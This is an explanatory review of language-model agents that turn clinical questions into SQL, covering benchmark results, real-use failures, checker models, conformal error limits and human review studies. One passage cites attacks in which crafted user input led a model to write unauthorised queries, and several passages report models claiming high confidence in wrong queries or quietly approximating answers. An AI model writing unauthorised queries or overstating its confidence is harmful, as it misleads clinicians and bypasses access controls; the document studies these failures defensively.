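An agent can inspect tables and revise its work, so it may catch some of these errors before a person sees the answer. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in ASCENT, a system that the German drug company Bayer uses to analyse patient data under expert supervision. ASCENT has 31 tools that a suitable model can call. With them, an agent can inspect a database, translate a term such as "ischaemic stroke" into codes, see how many patients have each code, turn a question into SQL, build groups of patients and search the literature. The agent can also write its own SQL.

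EpiTrap is a test in which each question invites one mistake that epidemiologists already know about. The agent gets no warning about the mistake. It passes if its reasoning and SQL avoid the mistake by any method, and fails if it never runs a query.

One question is how many patients had a blood glucose reading above 250 mg/dL. The database stores some readings in mg/dL and others in mmol/L, and 250 mg/dL is about 13.9 mmol/L. A query that compares the raw numbers with 250 leaves out a patient with a dangerously high reading of 20 mmol/L, which equals 360 mg/dL. The agent has to convert the units and remove impossible values before it applies the threshold.

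A query for the one-year incidence of gout, meaning the rate of new cases, can wrongly include people who already had the disease. Suppose 40 of 1,000 adults have a gout diagnosis on record this year, but 30 of them already had gout. A query that counts all 40 gives a rate of 4%. The correct calculation removes the 30 existing cases from both the case count and the population, which leaves 10 in 970, or about 1%.

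A third request is for the cervical cancer screening rate among adult women. Women who have had a total hysterectomy, which removes the womb and cervix, are not eligible for routine screening. If 600 of 1,000 women had a screening test and 100 of the others have no cervix, the correct rate is 600 out of 900, or 67%. The SQL may count every test correctly but return 60% because it includes those 100 women in the denominator.

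The team compared agents against a fixed pipeline. The main results below come from 156 questions on American health records stored in the supplier's own format. The Sonnet 5 agents ran on Anthropic's agent software, and the gpt-oss agent ran on the LangGraph framework.

| System | Mistakes avoided | Seconds per question | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 50% | 231 | 3.0 |
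| Sonnet 5 agent | 75% | 565 | 9.4 |
| Sonnet 5 agent told to criticise its own work | 83% | 631 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 5 agent writing all its own SQL | 76% | 197 | 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b agent | 53% | 465 | 3.8 |

The best agent avoided the mistake in about 50 more questions than the pipeline, but it took 2.7 times as long and made almost five times as many tool calls. Across all ten set-ups with the two stronger models, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average gain was 27 percentage points. On a parallel set of questions about records in a standardised format, it was 20 points.

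Avoiding mistakes did not always take extra time. Without ASCENT's ready-made SQL tools, Sonnet 5 wrote every query itself. It made more calls but finished faster than the pipeline, and still avoided 76% of the mistakes. Telling an agent to criticise its own interpretation and results helped in Anthropic's software, but not consistently elsewhere. On average, this instruction increased tool calls by 27% and running time by 13%.

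The weaker model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed no gain over the pipeline. Its four set-ups avoided between 38% and 54% of the mistakes, on average three percentage points below the pipeline, a difference that could be due to chance. It made only about four tool calls per question, so it seldom looked again even though it could.

These scores are an upper bound on how often the answers were right. Each question tests for only one mistake, so an agent that converts every glucose reading correctly but then counts readings instead of patients still passes. A score of 83% means at least 17% of the answers were wrong or missing, and the real share could be much higher.

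The evaluation also has limits. Two models graded each answer and agreed on 82% of them, and a third model decided the rest. Models also drafted the questions, which the researchers then edited. The agents used more computation than the pipeline, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from revising queries and how much from the extra computation.

### What went wrong in real use

Thirty-six people made 13,002 calls to ASCENT between 12 July and 21 September 2026. Ziletti and colleagues reviewed the logs and the users' reports and found several kinds of failure in queries that had run normally.

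Some queries answered the wrong question because they used the wrong population, starting date or unit, or counted billing records instead of hospital stays. In other cases, the software that expands a medical term into codes made the definition wider than the researcher intended, or produced a list that looked complete but lacked codes the hospitals used.

If a field is blank for most patients, its average describes only the few who have a value, but the answer may present it as the average for all patients. A missing diagnosis can mean that no doctor looked for the disease, rather than that the patient didn't have it. Mixed units, incomplete follow-up or a small change in the time window could also alter a result substantially.

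The consequential mistakes were all silent errors, so a successful run proved only that the SQL was valid, and users had to ask whether the result made clinical sense. They often found a wrong table, unit or code system after noticing an unexpected zero, a near-perfect match between two groups or a count far from what a clinician would expect. This check works best for large errors. A semaglutide count of 205 instead of 240 would probably look fine to anyone who did not already know the answer. Ziletti and colleagues describe their findings from real use as preliminary and give no rate for any failure.

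A mistake in one answer can carry over into the answers to follow-up questions. In the study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 14 physicians explored a hospital database in conversation with an agent built on GPT-5.4, and the researchers later judged 134 of 186 answers (72%) correct. About a quarter of the 52 wrong answers involved an error carried through the conversation, often because the agent had defined a group of patients wrongly and reused the definition without checking it. If the pharmacist gets a wrong list of patients on semaglutide and then asks for their average age, weight and dose, all three answers may be wrong.

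### How far routine questions are solved

Ziletti and colleagues also argue for automation. They consider routine descriptive questions largely automated, with accuracy above 95%, and reserve expert judgement for research-level epidemiology. Users reported that in a guided session they finished tasks that would ordinarily take days or weeks of writing SQL and compiling code lists.

In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) put 109 questions from epidemiologists to five models in four set-ups, and 95.6% of the answers matched the reference. A typical question asked how many patients over 17 had atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. Even this question is ambiguous, because "over 17" could mean the patient's age now or at the first diagnosis.

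The reference usually followed the reading that the models chose by default. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi spelled out several readings of each question and required the right answer to each, accuracy fell to 74.4% across the five models, although the best, Gemini 3 Pro, stayed around 90%. A user who intends a less common reading is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than the headline figure suggests.

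*Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses in liver diseases* describes an assistant that handled simple counts and medians reliably but had trouble with complex or ambiguous requests. Overall, it produced the right output for 63.3% of test prompts, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 80%.

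## Automatic checks on a query, and when the system should decline to answer

Most wrong queries run without an error, so an application needs another way to decide whether to show the result. It can restrict what a query may read or change, run it as a test, have a second model review it, or compare it with other attempts at the same question. It can also decline to answer. The simplest checks are reliable but don't test whether the query matches what the user meant. Checks that do test this catch only some errors and reject some good queries.

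### Access limits

*M3* lets models query hospital records from Boston. Users must log in, and a filter blocks any query that would change or delete data. The software also caps the size of each result, limits how often each user can send requests, and keeps a log. The researchers describe these as design features and have not formally tested them against attack.

Such limits can stop an agent from deleting records or a user from copying a whole database. They would not stop the query that leaves out semaglutide tablets, because that query only reads tables the pharmacist is allowed to read.

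The database has to enforce these permissions, because the model may not. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) notes that current models for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query, try to capture the question's meaning and rely on database permissions to filter the query later. It also cites attacks in which a user's carefully worded input led a model to write an unauthorised query. This can also happen without an attack. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a model may use a forbidden table or column even when a correct query would need only permitted ones. If a receptionist asks how many appointments a clinic had last week, the model might unnecessarily join the diagnosis table. A database that denies receptionists access to that table will refuse the query, whereas the model might not follow an instruction to avoid it.

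### Syntax checks and trial runs

A trial run catches mistakes that make a database reject a query, but not mistakes that let the query run and return the wrong result. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) measured how well a successful run predicts a correct query. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote queries for 800 questions about eight databases, and 45.1% of them returned the same result as a query written by a person. Richardson then scored several possible signs of a correct query by how often each ranked a correct query above a wrong one, with 1.0 being a perfect score. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows scored 0.500, which is no better than chance.

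A trial run cannot detect most of the errors. For example, a query that calculates a screening rate with the wrong denominator still runs without an error. Accuracy was only 28% for questions that needed a ratio, a percentage or other arithmetic. It was 48% for queries that joined no tables and 45% for those with three or more joins, so finding and connecting the right tables was not the main difficulty.

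### Questions the database cannot answer

Some questions have no correct query because the database does not hold the information. A model may then use the closest data it can find. *M3* tested this with gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model that can run on a laptop. It answered 93 of 100 answerable questions correctly, about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4, with 94. gpt-oss-20B declined 69 of 100 unanswerable questions, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 77%.

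In 12 of the other cases, the model ran a valid query but mislabelled real data. For example, it returned event numbers from the table of costs when asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients. In 15 cases it ignored the database and offered general knowledge, such as the side effects of the anaesthetic propofol. The last four included requests for clarification and misread questions. A reader may notice that a description of side effects contains no patient data, but a list of event numbers labelled as invoice numbers looks like a proper answer.

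About a fifth of the questions in the full test set were unanswerable. Given 1,000 questions in that proportion, the system would answer about 56 of the 800 answerable ones incorrectly and fail to decline about 62 of the 200 unanswerable ones. A test that used only answerable questions would miss more than half of these failures. The researchers did not test Claude on the unanswerable questions, so the result provides little evidence about larger models.

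Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes a system that answers only question types fixed in advance and declines any question that fits none of them. Ordinary software turns each type into a query. A language model may help match the user's words to a type and may phrase the reply, but it never writes the query or produces the number. Before the query runs, the system restates the question in plain words and waits for the user to agree.

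For the pharmacist, one question type might be "patients with a given condition who have a current prescription for a given drug". If the model mistook PERT for pertuzumab, the restated question would name the cancer drug and the pharmacist could reject it. The system doesn't have to estimate its own confidence, and the same confirmed question always produces the same query. But it can answer far fewer questions. A pharmacist who wanted to know how many patients had switched from another drug would get no answer until someone added that question type. If the code list for a type were faulty, everyone who used that type would also get the same wrong count. Wu draws on a system that ran for two years at Apple but publishes no accuracy figures for it.

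### A second model as checker

Most systems let the model write its own SQL, so they need a check on the finished query. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests models that perform this check. It contains 4,200 question-query pairs based on three hospital databases, with queries written by seven text-to-SQL systems. For each pair, the checker chooses one of four verdicts, and each verdict is correct for 1,050 pairs.

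The checker should keep a correct query and repair a wrong one, such as a query that counts admissions when the user asked for a count of people. It should mark a question as ambiguous if the user has to clarify it, such as a request for patients who received a drug "in enough doses". It should mark a question as unanswerable if the database lacks the information, such as a question about family visits.

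The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, used in several ways. The single-pass method assesses the question and the query together in one step. The two-stage method first classifies the question, then examines the query only if the question is classified as answerable. A hybrid gives the single-pass checker the first-stage classification as advice.

| Method | Correct queries kept | Wrong queries repaired | Ambiguous questions recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
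|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 97.9% | 49.6% | 31.6% | 70.7% |
| Two-stage | 80.4% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 93.0% |
| Hybrid | 95.5% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 86.6% |

The two-stage method detects many more unanswerable questions because it checks separately whether a question can be answered. But its first stage rejects nearly a fifth of the questions that already have a correct query. The users who asked those questions get a refusal instead of the right answer, which is annoying but seldom dangerous.

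The better method depends on the mix of questions. If a service receives eight questions with correct queries for every unanswerable one, switching from the single-pass to the two-stage method would lose about six correct answers for each additional unanswerable question recognised. Switching to the hybrid would lose about one. The test has equal numbers of each kind of case, so its averages do not predict how a checker would perform in a hospital.

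The single-pass checker's handling of wrong queries is more worrying. It returned a query in 97.6% of these cases and a correct one in 49.6%, so 48% of the wrong queries were still wrong after passing the check. It repaired about half of the mistakes in table names, joins and search values, but only 28% of those that required restructuring the query. Letting the model criticise and revise its own work raised the overall repair rate by only about two percentage points.

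Every method had the most trouble with ambiguous questions. When the question was only "Albumin?" and the query found nothing, a model might rewrite the query until it returned something, even though the user had not said what they wanted to know about albumin. A trial run makes this worse, because the model treats the empty result as the problem. Four other models showed similar patterns, but all the models are now old, and the databases had only five to ten tables.

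Richardson also asked models how likely each query was to be correct. The models saw the question, a description of the tables and the query, but not its result. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.724 on queries it had written itself, while GPT-4o scored 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.776. GPT-4o and Claude tended to make different mistakes, and combining their judgements raised the score to 0.822.

The strength of the checker matters. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 0.677 when it judged queries by a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini. Self-correction was no substitute for a separate check. After one round, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

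A hospital could train a small checker on labelled queries from its own database. Richardson's trained checkers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases used in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. No checker of this kind can detect whether the pharmacist wanted to include patients who take Wegovy to lose weight, or whether one practice's records failed to load.

### Confidence from repeated attempts

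Another approach is to ask the same model the same question many times and see how often it gets the same result. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version. The model writes 50 queries for each question, and the software runs them and groups those that return the same result. The system takes its answer from the largest group, and that group's share of the queries is the confidence score.

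Suppose 38 of the pharmacist's 50 queries return 240, nine return 205 and three return 310. The answer is 240 and the confidence is 76%. The system gives the answer if its threshold is 70% and declines if its threshold is 80%.

To choose the threshold, developers need a set of questions whose answers someone has already labelled right or wrong. They try different thresholds on this set and take the lowest one that satisfies

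(wrong answers given + 1) / (labelled questions + 1) ≤ target rate.

With 254 labelled questions and a target of 10%, conformal risk control allows the system at most 24 wrong answers on those questions. The calculation adds one to both the number of wrong answers and the number of questions, in case the system answers the next question wrongly. So 24 wrong answers give 25/255, or 9.8%, while 25 would give 26/255, or 10.2%. If new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the labels are right, the chance of returning a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%. Declining a question does not count as an error.

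The method can catch unstable answers but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If all 50 queries leave out the semaglutide tablets, they all return 205 and the confidence is 100%. In Richardson's test, measures of agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.68, below the model checkers. Agreement was especially unreliable on the simpler queries, where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

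Ziletti and D'Ambrosi made more use of disagreement by separating two causes of it. Their system writes several readings of a question and then several queries for each reading. If the readings differ, it should ask the user which one they meant. If queries for the same reading give different answers, it should send the query to an expert.

In their test on epidemiologists' questions, about a quarter of the answers scored high on both kinds of disagreement, and these contained 51% of the errors. Reviewing them would catch twice as many errors as reviewing a random quarter, but would miss the other half. Even in the quarter with the least disagreement, 1.5% of answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the five models, tended to repeat the same mistake, so as models improve, checking for disagreement may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

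### The least a system can decline

If the target error rate is lower than the model's own, the system must decline some questions, however good its confidence score is. Suppose a model would get 250 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the hospital wants wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. Even if the system could recognise every mistake in advance, it would have to decline 150 questions to reduce the number of wrong answers to 100.

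However, the system has answered only 850 questions, so 11.8% of its answers are wrong. To bring that figure down to 10%, it has to decline more. If it declines a share d of all questions, and all of those would have been wrong, the error rate among its answers is (0.25 − d)/(1 − d). Setting this to 0.10 gives

d = (0.25 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 16.7%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves the general form. To reduce the error rate among the questions it answers from μ to α, the system must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all questions. It reaches this minimum only if its confidence score ranks the errors perfectly. If the hospital instead counts errors as a share of all questions, including those declined, the minimum is μ − α.

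The two ways of counting differ far more when the confidence score is poor.

| How the system declines | Declined | Answered | Wrong answers | Share of all questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 25% |
| Perfect knowledge, target over all questions | 150 | 850 | 100 | 10% | 11.8% |
| Perfect knowledge, target over answers | 167 | 833 | 83 | 8.3% | 10% |
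| At random, target over all questions | 600 | 400 | 100 | 10% | 25% |

In the last row, the system meets its 10% target by refusing most questions, yet a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. A doctor reading an answer needs to know how often the answers given are wrong, which the last column shows, but the method that Liu, Qiao and colleagues studied controls the figure in the column before it.

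Confidence scores are far from perfect in practice. When Richardson combined all the signals to decide which of GPT-4o-mini's queries to trust, the system answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong. Given the model's base error rate of about 55%, a perfect score would have let the system answer about 59% of questions with the same 24% error rate.

### Why a 10% limit let through up to 20%

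In September 2026, Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested whether the promised error limit holds when people judge the answers. They work at a hospital in Chongqing, China, but took their 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a general benchmark with databases on subjects such as cars, dogs and countries. For each model, they used half the questions to set a 10% limit and the other half to measure errors, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

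Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models, without knowing the confidence scores or the benchmark's labels. They agreed 97.9% of the time on whether an answer was correct. The percentages below are shares of all questions, so the error rate among the answers given was higher.

| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's usual labels, used to set the threshold | 9.9% | 9.8% |
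| Stricter labels from many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The system stayed within its promised error limit on both models when scored with its own labels, but experts found about twice as many wrong answers as promised. The labels were inaccurate. The usual labelling method runs the model's query and a reference query on one database, and marks the answer as right if the results match. This method can mislabel answers in two ways.

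First, different queries can return the same result by coincidence, especially on a small database. For example, a query that counts prescriptions matches one that counts patients if no patient in the data has more than one prescription. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries gave identical results on the database supplied with the benchmark. When they ran those pairs on a larger collection of databases, only three pairs still matched on all of them.

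Second, the reference query may be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions had a defective reference query, with a range of 12% to 23%. One question asked for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searched for the name in lower case and found nothing, so a model that found the number would be labelled wrong. Another reference query treated fuel economy figures as text, sorted them alphabetically and named the wrong car as the most economical.

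Faulty reference queries make the threshold stricter than necessary when they cause right answers to be counted as wrong, and too loose when the model makes the same mistake and its wrong answer is counted as right. For both models, the experts found more risk than the labels had indicated.

Stricter labels, which required the two queries to match on dozens of databases, did not solve the problem. They removed most coincidental matches but left the faulty reference queries in place. They understated the experts' figure for one model and overstated it for the other. Setting the threshold with these labels lowered the expert-judged error rate by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 10%.

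The experts covered only two models and one benchmark, so another system might miss its target by a larger or smaller margin. But *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* found faulty labels throughout two other widely used test sets as well. One of these is a selection from BIRD, the benchmark that supplied Richardson's 800 questions, so Richardson's scores may be somewhat inaccurate too.

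### What the guarantee tells a hospital

A 10% guarantee means that a hospital's system should on average give wrong answers to no more than 10% of questions like those used to set the threshold, with "wrong" defined by the system's labels. The guarantee is useful for comparing systems or deciding whether one is ready for a trial, but it does not mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right.

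The average error rate can also be within the limit when the system does badly on one group of questions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions concern a single patient and the system gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 200 are counts across a population and it gets 40% wrong. Its 96 wrong answers are within the 10% limit, but nobody should rely on its population counts. Since models make many more mistakes on population questions, it would be sensible for a hospital to set a separate threshold for them.

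The guarantee also lapses when the questions or the data change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. In the 16 transfers where the model's base error rate was above the target, the system exceeded its limit 14 times. A hospital that buys a system with a threshold set elsewhere should therefore expect to set its own, and to check it again after changing its record software or coding system.

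Its labels also need checking. If one practice's records are missing, a reference query and the model's query will return the same count, and the answer will be labelled correct even though the count is too low. Someone who knows the data has to judge at least some of the answers independently. The formula also requires at least 9 labelled questions for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, even if the system makes no mistakes on them. With 99 questions and a 1% limit, a single wrong answer above the threshold means the threshold must be raised.

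## How people check a query they did not write

Automatic checks let many wrong queries through, so someone often has to read a query and judge whether it answers the question. System designers tend to treat this as easy. Boyle and colleagues, for example, designed their Nottingham system on the view that queries "are easy to verify but labour intensive to produce".

Reading a query is faster than writing one, but a reader needs much of the same knowledge and can more easily overlook a choice. To write the semaglutide query by hand, a pharmacist would have to learn SQL, find the right tables and search hundreds of candidate codes, whereas reading the finished query might take a minute. But anyone who writes the query has to decide how recent a prescription must be, while someone who reads a query with no date rule may never think to ask whether it needs one.

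### Plain logic over named concepts

ClinQueryAgent, the Nottingham system, is meant to let people who cannot read SQL check a query. Analysts at the NHS board for Nottingham and Nottinghamshire have defined 16,452 "concepts", which are named sets of medical codes, sometimes with a time limit. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, expresses a request as simple logic, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". Ordinary software turns this into SQL and runs it, and the user opens a link to see the patients.

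The agent can search the names of concepts but never receives patient data, so the board can use a commercial model in the cloud. The drawback is that only the user can react to an unexpected zero in the results, the kind of clue that helped ASCENT's users find several errors.

Boyle and colleagues tested the system by comparing the patients each query found with those a reference query found. They scored the overlap with F1, which combines recall and precision and equals 1 when the two groups are identical. In some set-ups, the main agent handed the search for concepts to a sub-agent, which could also consult an outside medical vocabulary.

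| Questions | Set-up | Main agent alone | With sub-agent | With sub-agent and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 real requests from staff | One per chat | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 82 real requests from staff | All in one chat | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 39 epidemiology questions | One per chat | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 39 epidemiology questions | All in one chat | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 questions with drug brand names | One per chat | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

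Even the best result on real requests left many errors for a checker to find. Recall averaged 0.76 and precision 0.85, so on average a list missed about a quarter of the right patients, and about 15% of the patients on it did not belong. Because these are averages over many questions, a mix of perfect and useless lists could produce the same figures.

The sub-agent reduced token use most in long chats, where hundreds of search results piled up in the main agent's history if it did its own searching. Delegating the search cut token use by 93% on the epidemiology questions, from 855,427 to 56,277 per question, and by 74% on the real requests. With only one question per chat, delegation slightly increased token use on the epidemiology questions, from 35,299 to 38,693.

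Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 staff had 354 chats with the system. Technology staff used it most, including the analysts who already query patient data as part of their job. Doctors, pharmacists and practice managers also used it.

### Whether users can verify it without programming skill

Boyle and colleagues say that users need no programming expertise to verify the output. This is plausible for mistakes that show up in the logic. For example, when the agent mistook PERT for pertuzumab, a cancer drug, the pharmacist could see the drug's name there.

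An error inside a correctly named concept is much harder to spot. "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide" stands for 163 diabetes codes, 12 semaglutide codes and a three-month rule. One of the diabetes codes means a history of the disease, so the count could include someone in remission. If the semaglutide concept left out the tablets, the count would fall from 240 to 205, but the logic would read the same. Finding this error takes knowledge of medical coding, which many people who can read the logic do not have.

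Shared concepts have the advantage that an analyst can check a code list once for all later queries, although any missed mistake also carries over. The system cannot create new concepts, and it can apply a time limit only if an analyst has already built one into a concept. These limits can lead the agent to approximate. When a data analyst asked how common personality disorders were among people aged 15 and over, the agent failed to find the existing concept for that age group, proceeded as if there were none, and gave an approximate answer.

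There is little evidence on how well users checked the results. Users rated 47 of the 354 chats and marked 29 as useful. In five of those 29, they had not opened the patient list. They opened the list in 65% of all chats, which Boyle and colleagues take as a sign that the answer looked potentially correct. But a user might also open a list because they doubt it. The researchers did not plant wrong queries to see how many of them users would catch, so the claim about verification remains untested.

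### Writing SQL by hand or checking a model's SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave the same 12 questions about books, countries and American legislators to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own queries, and the other ten used a commercial product in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL and the user could read, edit and rerun it.

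| Outcome | With the model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% (55 of 120) | 64% (77 of 120) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

People with the model spent 31% less time per question but made more mistakes, so the two groups produced about as many correct answers in a given amount of time. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a 39-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain.

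One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the model submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four could read SQL and could see the query.

Recordings of people thinking aloud suggest that those using the model checked its work. They left much of the initial search for tables to the model and concentrated on whether its SQL matched the question. But a colleague's approval of a query is weak evidence that it is correct. With the model, people answered correctly on 57% of the tasks where they made a positive remark and 38% of those where they did not. When they wrote queries by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

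The study has several limits besides its size. The product timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 tasks, and without that person the gap in accuracy narrows to 14 points. Each question came with a hint that named the relevant columns, which made the tasks less ambiguous than real requests. Participants received a flat fee, so wrong answers did not reduce their pay. Only four of the model's users left recordings clear enough to analyse. The software did not keep the model's original queries, so nobody can tell how often users fixed a bad query or broke a good one. GPT-4o is also old, and a current model would probably give users better SQL to start from.

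The first version of the paper reported the opposite result on accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng dropped those figures after failing to trace them to graded answers, then regraded every submission.

### Displays that explain the query

A better display might make checking easier. SQLucid, a research tool, describes each step of a query in plain English, highlights the columns the step uses, and shows the intermediate result. If a step is wrong, the user edits the sentence and the software rewrites that part of the SQL. For example, if the user asked for the first quarter but the query covers only January, the user can change the step to "between January and March".

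Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested their tool, SQLucid, on 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Each student also used two older tools. MISP asks multiple-choice questions about parts of the query, and DIY explains the query's steps and offers drop-down menus for changing a table, column or value. Of the tasks they completed, students got 85% right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. The first query was right only about half the time with any of the tools, so students using SQLucid repaired many of the wrong ones. Students who had never used SQL solved 5.4 of their eight tasks on average, nearly as many as the 5.9 solved by fluent students.

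In a further test, eight people reached 81.6% accuracy with the written steps alone. Adding the highlighting and intermediate results raised accuracy only to 84.3%, though people finished more tasks and felt more confident.

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, found no such benefit from older displays. They asked 26 people to repair wrong queries written by three models. Participants succeeded 55% of the time when they edited the SQL directly, 56% with DIY, 60% with a diagram of the query and 53% with MISP, and these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.82). None of the tools saved a significant amount of time either, and 16 of the 26 participants ranked MISP's dialogue as the least useful option.

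The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of Ning and colleagues' participants thought that DIY's explanations helped them find errors, but half did not find the tool useful for fixing them. DIY's menus let users replace a wrong column but not add a missing step, which SQLucid allows. Tian and colleagues did not compare SQLucid with editing the SQL directly, so their result does not show that its users would do better than a competent reader of SQL.

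Neither study closely resembles a reviewer's job. Ning and colleagues used only wrong queries, while a reviewer has to notice the occasional wrong query among many correct ones. SQLucid's users rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7, although 15% of the answers they completed were wrong. A clear explanation can also make a wrong query more convincing.

### Debugging with a current model

People can ask another model to help them check a query. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, studied this with 16 people, from beginners to database professionals. Each query ran normally but contained a semantic error. One was supposed to find customers who had only visited petrol stations that stocked their preferred product, but it returned anyone who had visited such a station at least once. A query for patients whose glucose readings were all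 in range could go wrong in the same way.

Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks (74.4%) within the 20-minute limit when they used ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5), and 5 of 16 (31.2%) when they had only a search engine. Each person did three tasks with the model and just one without it, so the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. Across both conditions, only 24 of the 37 finished queries (64.9%) were correct.

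On each task, participants typically spent 5.5 minutes working out what the query did and what it was supposed to do, 1.3 minutes fixing it and 1.3 minutes verifying the fix. Most traced the logic clause by clause and ran the query to look at its output. Only five ran parts of it separately to see intermediate results, and only three compared individual rows with the requirements.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the faulty queries directly, it repaired them in 90% to 100% of attempts, but people working with the model produced a correct query in 23 of 43 attempts (53%). One likely reason is that participants gave the model too little information. Of 60 prompts that concerned a piece of SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor any information about the tables. Participants sometimes left this information out deliberately because they wanted to learn or to stay responsible for the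 answer.

This does not show that the person can be left out, because the model had a precise written statement of what the query should do. A pharmacist's request for "patients on semaglutide" is much less precise, and a second model would have to guess the missing details just as the first one did. A reviewer who asks a model for help should therefore give it the full purpose of the query, the table descriptions and the code lists, as well as the SQL.

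### Asking the user what they meant

The system can also ask the user for missing details before it settles on a query. Human experts have to do this too. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts to write queries for them. In 31.9% of these conversations, at least one request needed clarification.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about how to carry it out, such as how to round a number or treat a missing value. A pharmacist can easily say whether a query should include Wegovy, but may have no opinion on how to treat missing values until they see how much the choice changes the result.

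Showing users the consequences of each choice helps. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a panel of multiple-choice questions, with sliders for vague terms such as "high", where users can compare the query and result for each choice. The pharmacist might see 240 patients with Wegovy included and 225 without it, and choose the version that suits the budget. Chan and colleagues' tool groups the possible queries and starts with a question about the difference that narrows them down the most. In a study with 12 people, the tool helped participants recognise interpretations of the test questions that they had not anticipated.

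However, a system can offer only the choices it has identified. Hu and colleagues tested models on ambiguous questions with a simulated user who would answer any question they asked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 51% right. The smaller gpt-oss-120b got 26% right when it had to find the ambiguities itself and 52% when the researchers resolved them in advance, so failing to ask the right questions halved its score.

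Asking the user about every open choice would be tiresome. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) found that a system that did this in simulated sales tasks asked four questions each time, and that 79% of them made no difference to the answer. Their system runs the competing queries first and asks only when a choice changes the result. It asked less than one question per task on average and always reached the right answer, but the simulated users never made mistakes and the correct interpretation of the request was always among the candidates.

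Missing data can hide the need for a clarifying question by making two readings of a request return the same result. Liang and colleagues give the example of three completed orders worth $100 in total and a pending order with no amount recorded. Total revenue is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it. Similarly, if the Wegovy prescriptions had failed to load, both readings of the pharmacist's question would return 225. A system that compared only these results would not ask which reading was meant. Liang and colleagues' system avoids this by also running the queries on plausible corrected versions of the data, but someone has to suspect the gap and supply the corrections.

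### What a reviewer of the semaglutide query needs to see

People need more than the SQL and the final count to check a query properly. Suppose the group of practices has 60,000 registered patients, 4,000 of whom have type 2 diabetes. A useful display would include the following.

| Item | What it shows here | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Patients with type 2 diabetes and a current prescription for any semaglutide product, including Wegovy | The query includes weight-loss prescriptions, but the pharmacist is planning the diabetes budget |
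| Code list | All 163 diabetes codes and 12 semaglutide codes by name, with near matches that the agent rejected | The tablets are missing, so the count is 205 |
| Time window | The past three months, with start and end dates | There is no date rule, so the count is 310 |
| Denominator | 240 of 4,000 patients with type 2 diabetes, or 6% | The rate uses all 60,000 patients and comes out at 0.4% |
| Row counts at each filter | 60,000 registered, 4,000 with diabetes, 310 ever prescribed semaglutide, 240 prescribed it recently | A filter removes too many people, or a join turns 240 patients into 600 prescriptions |
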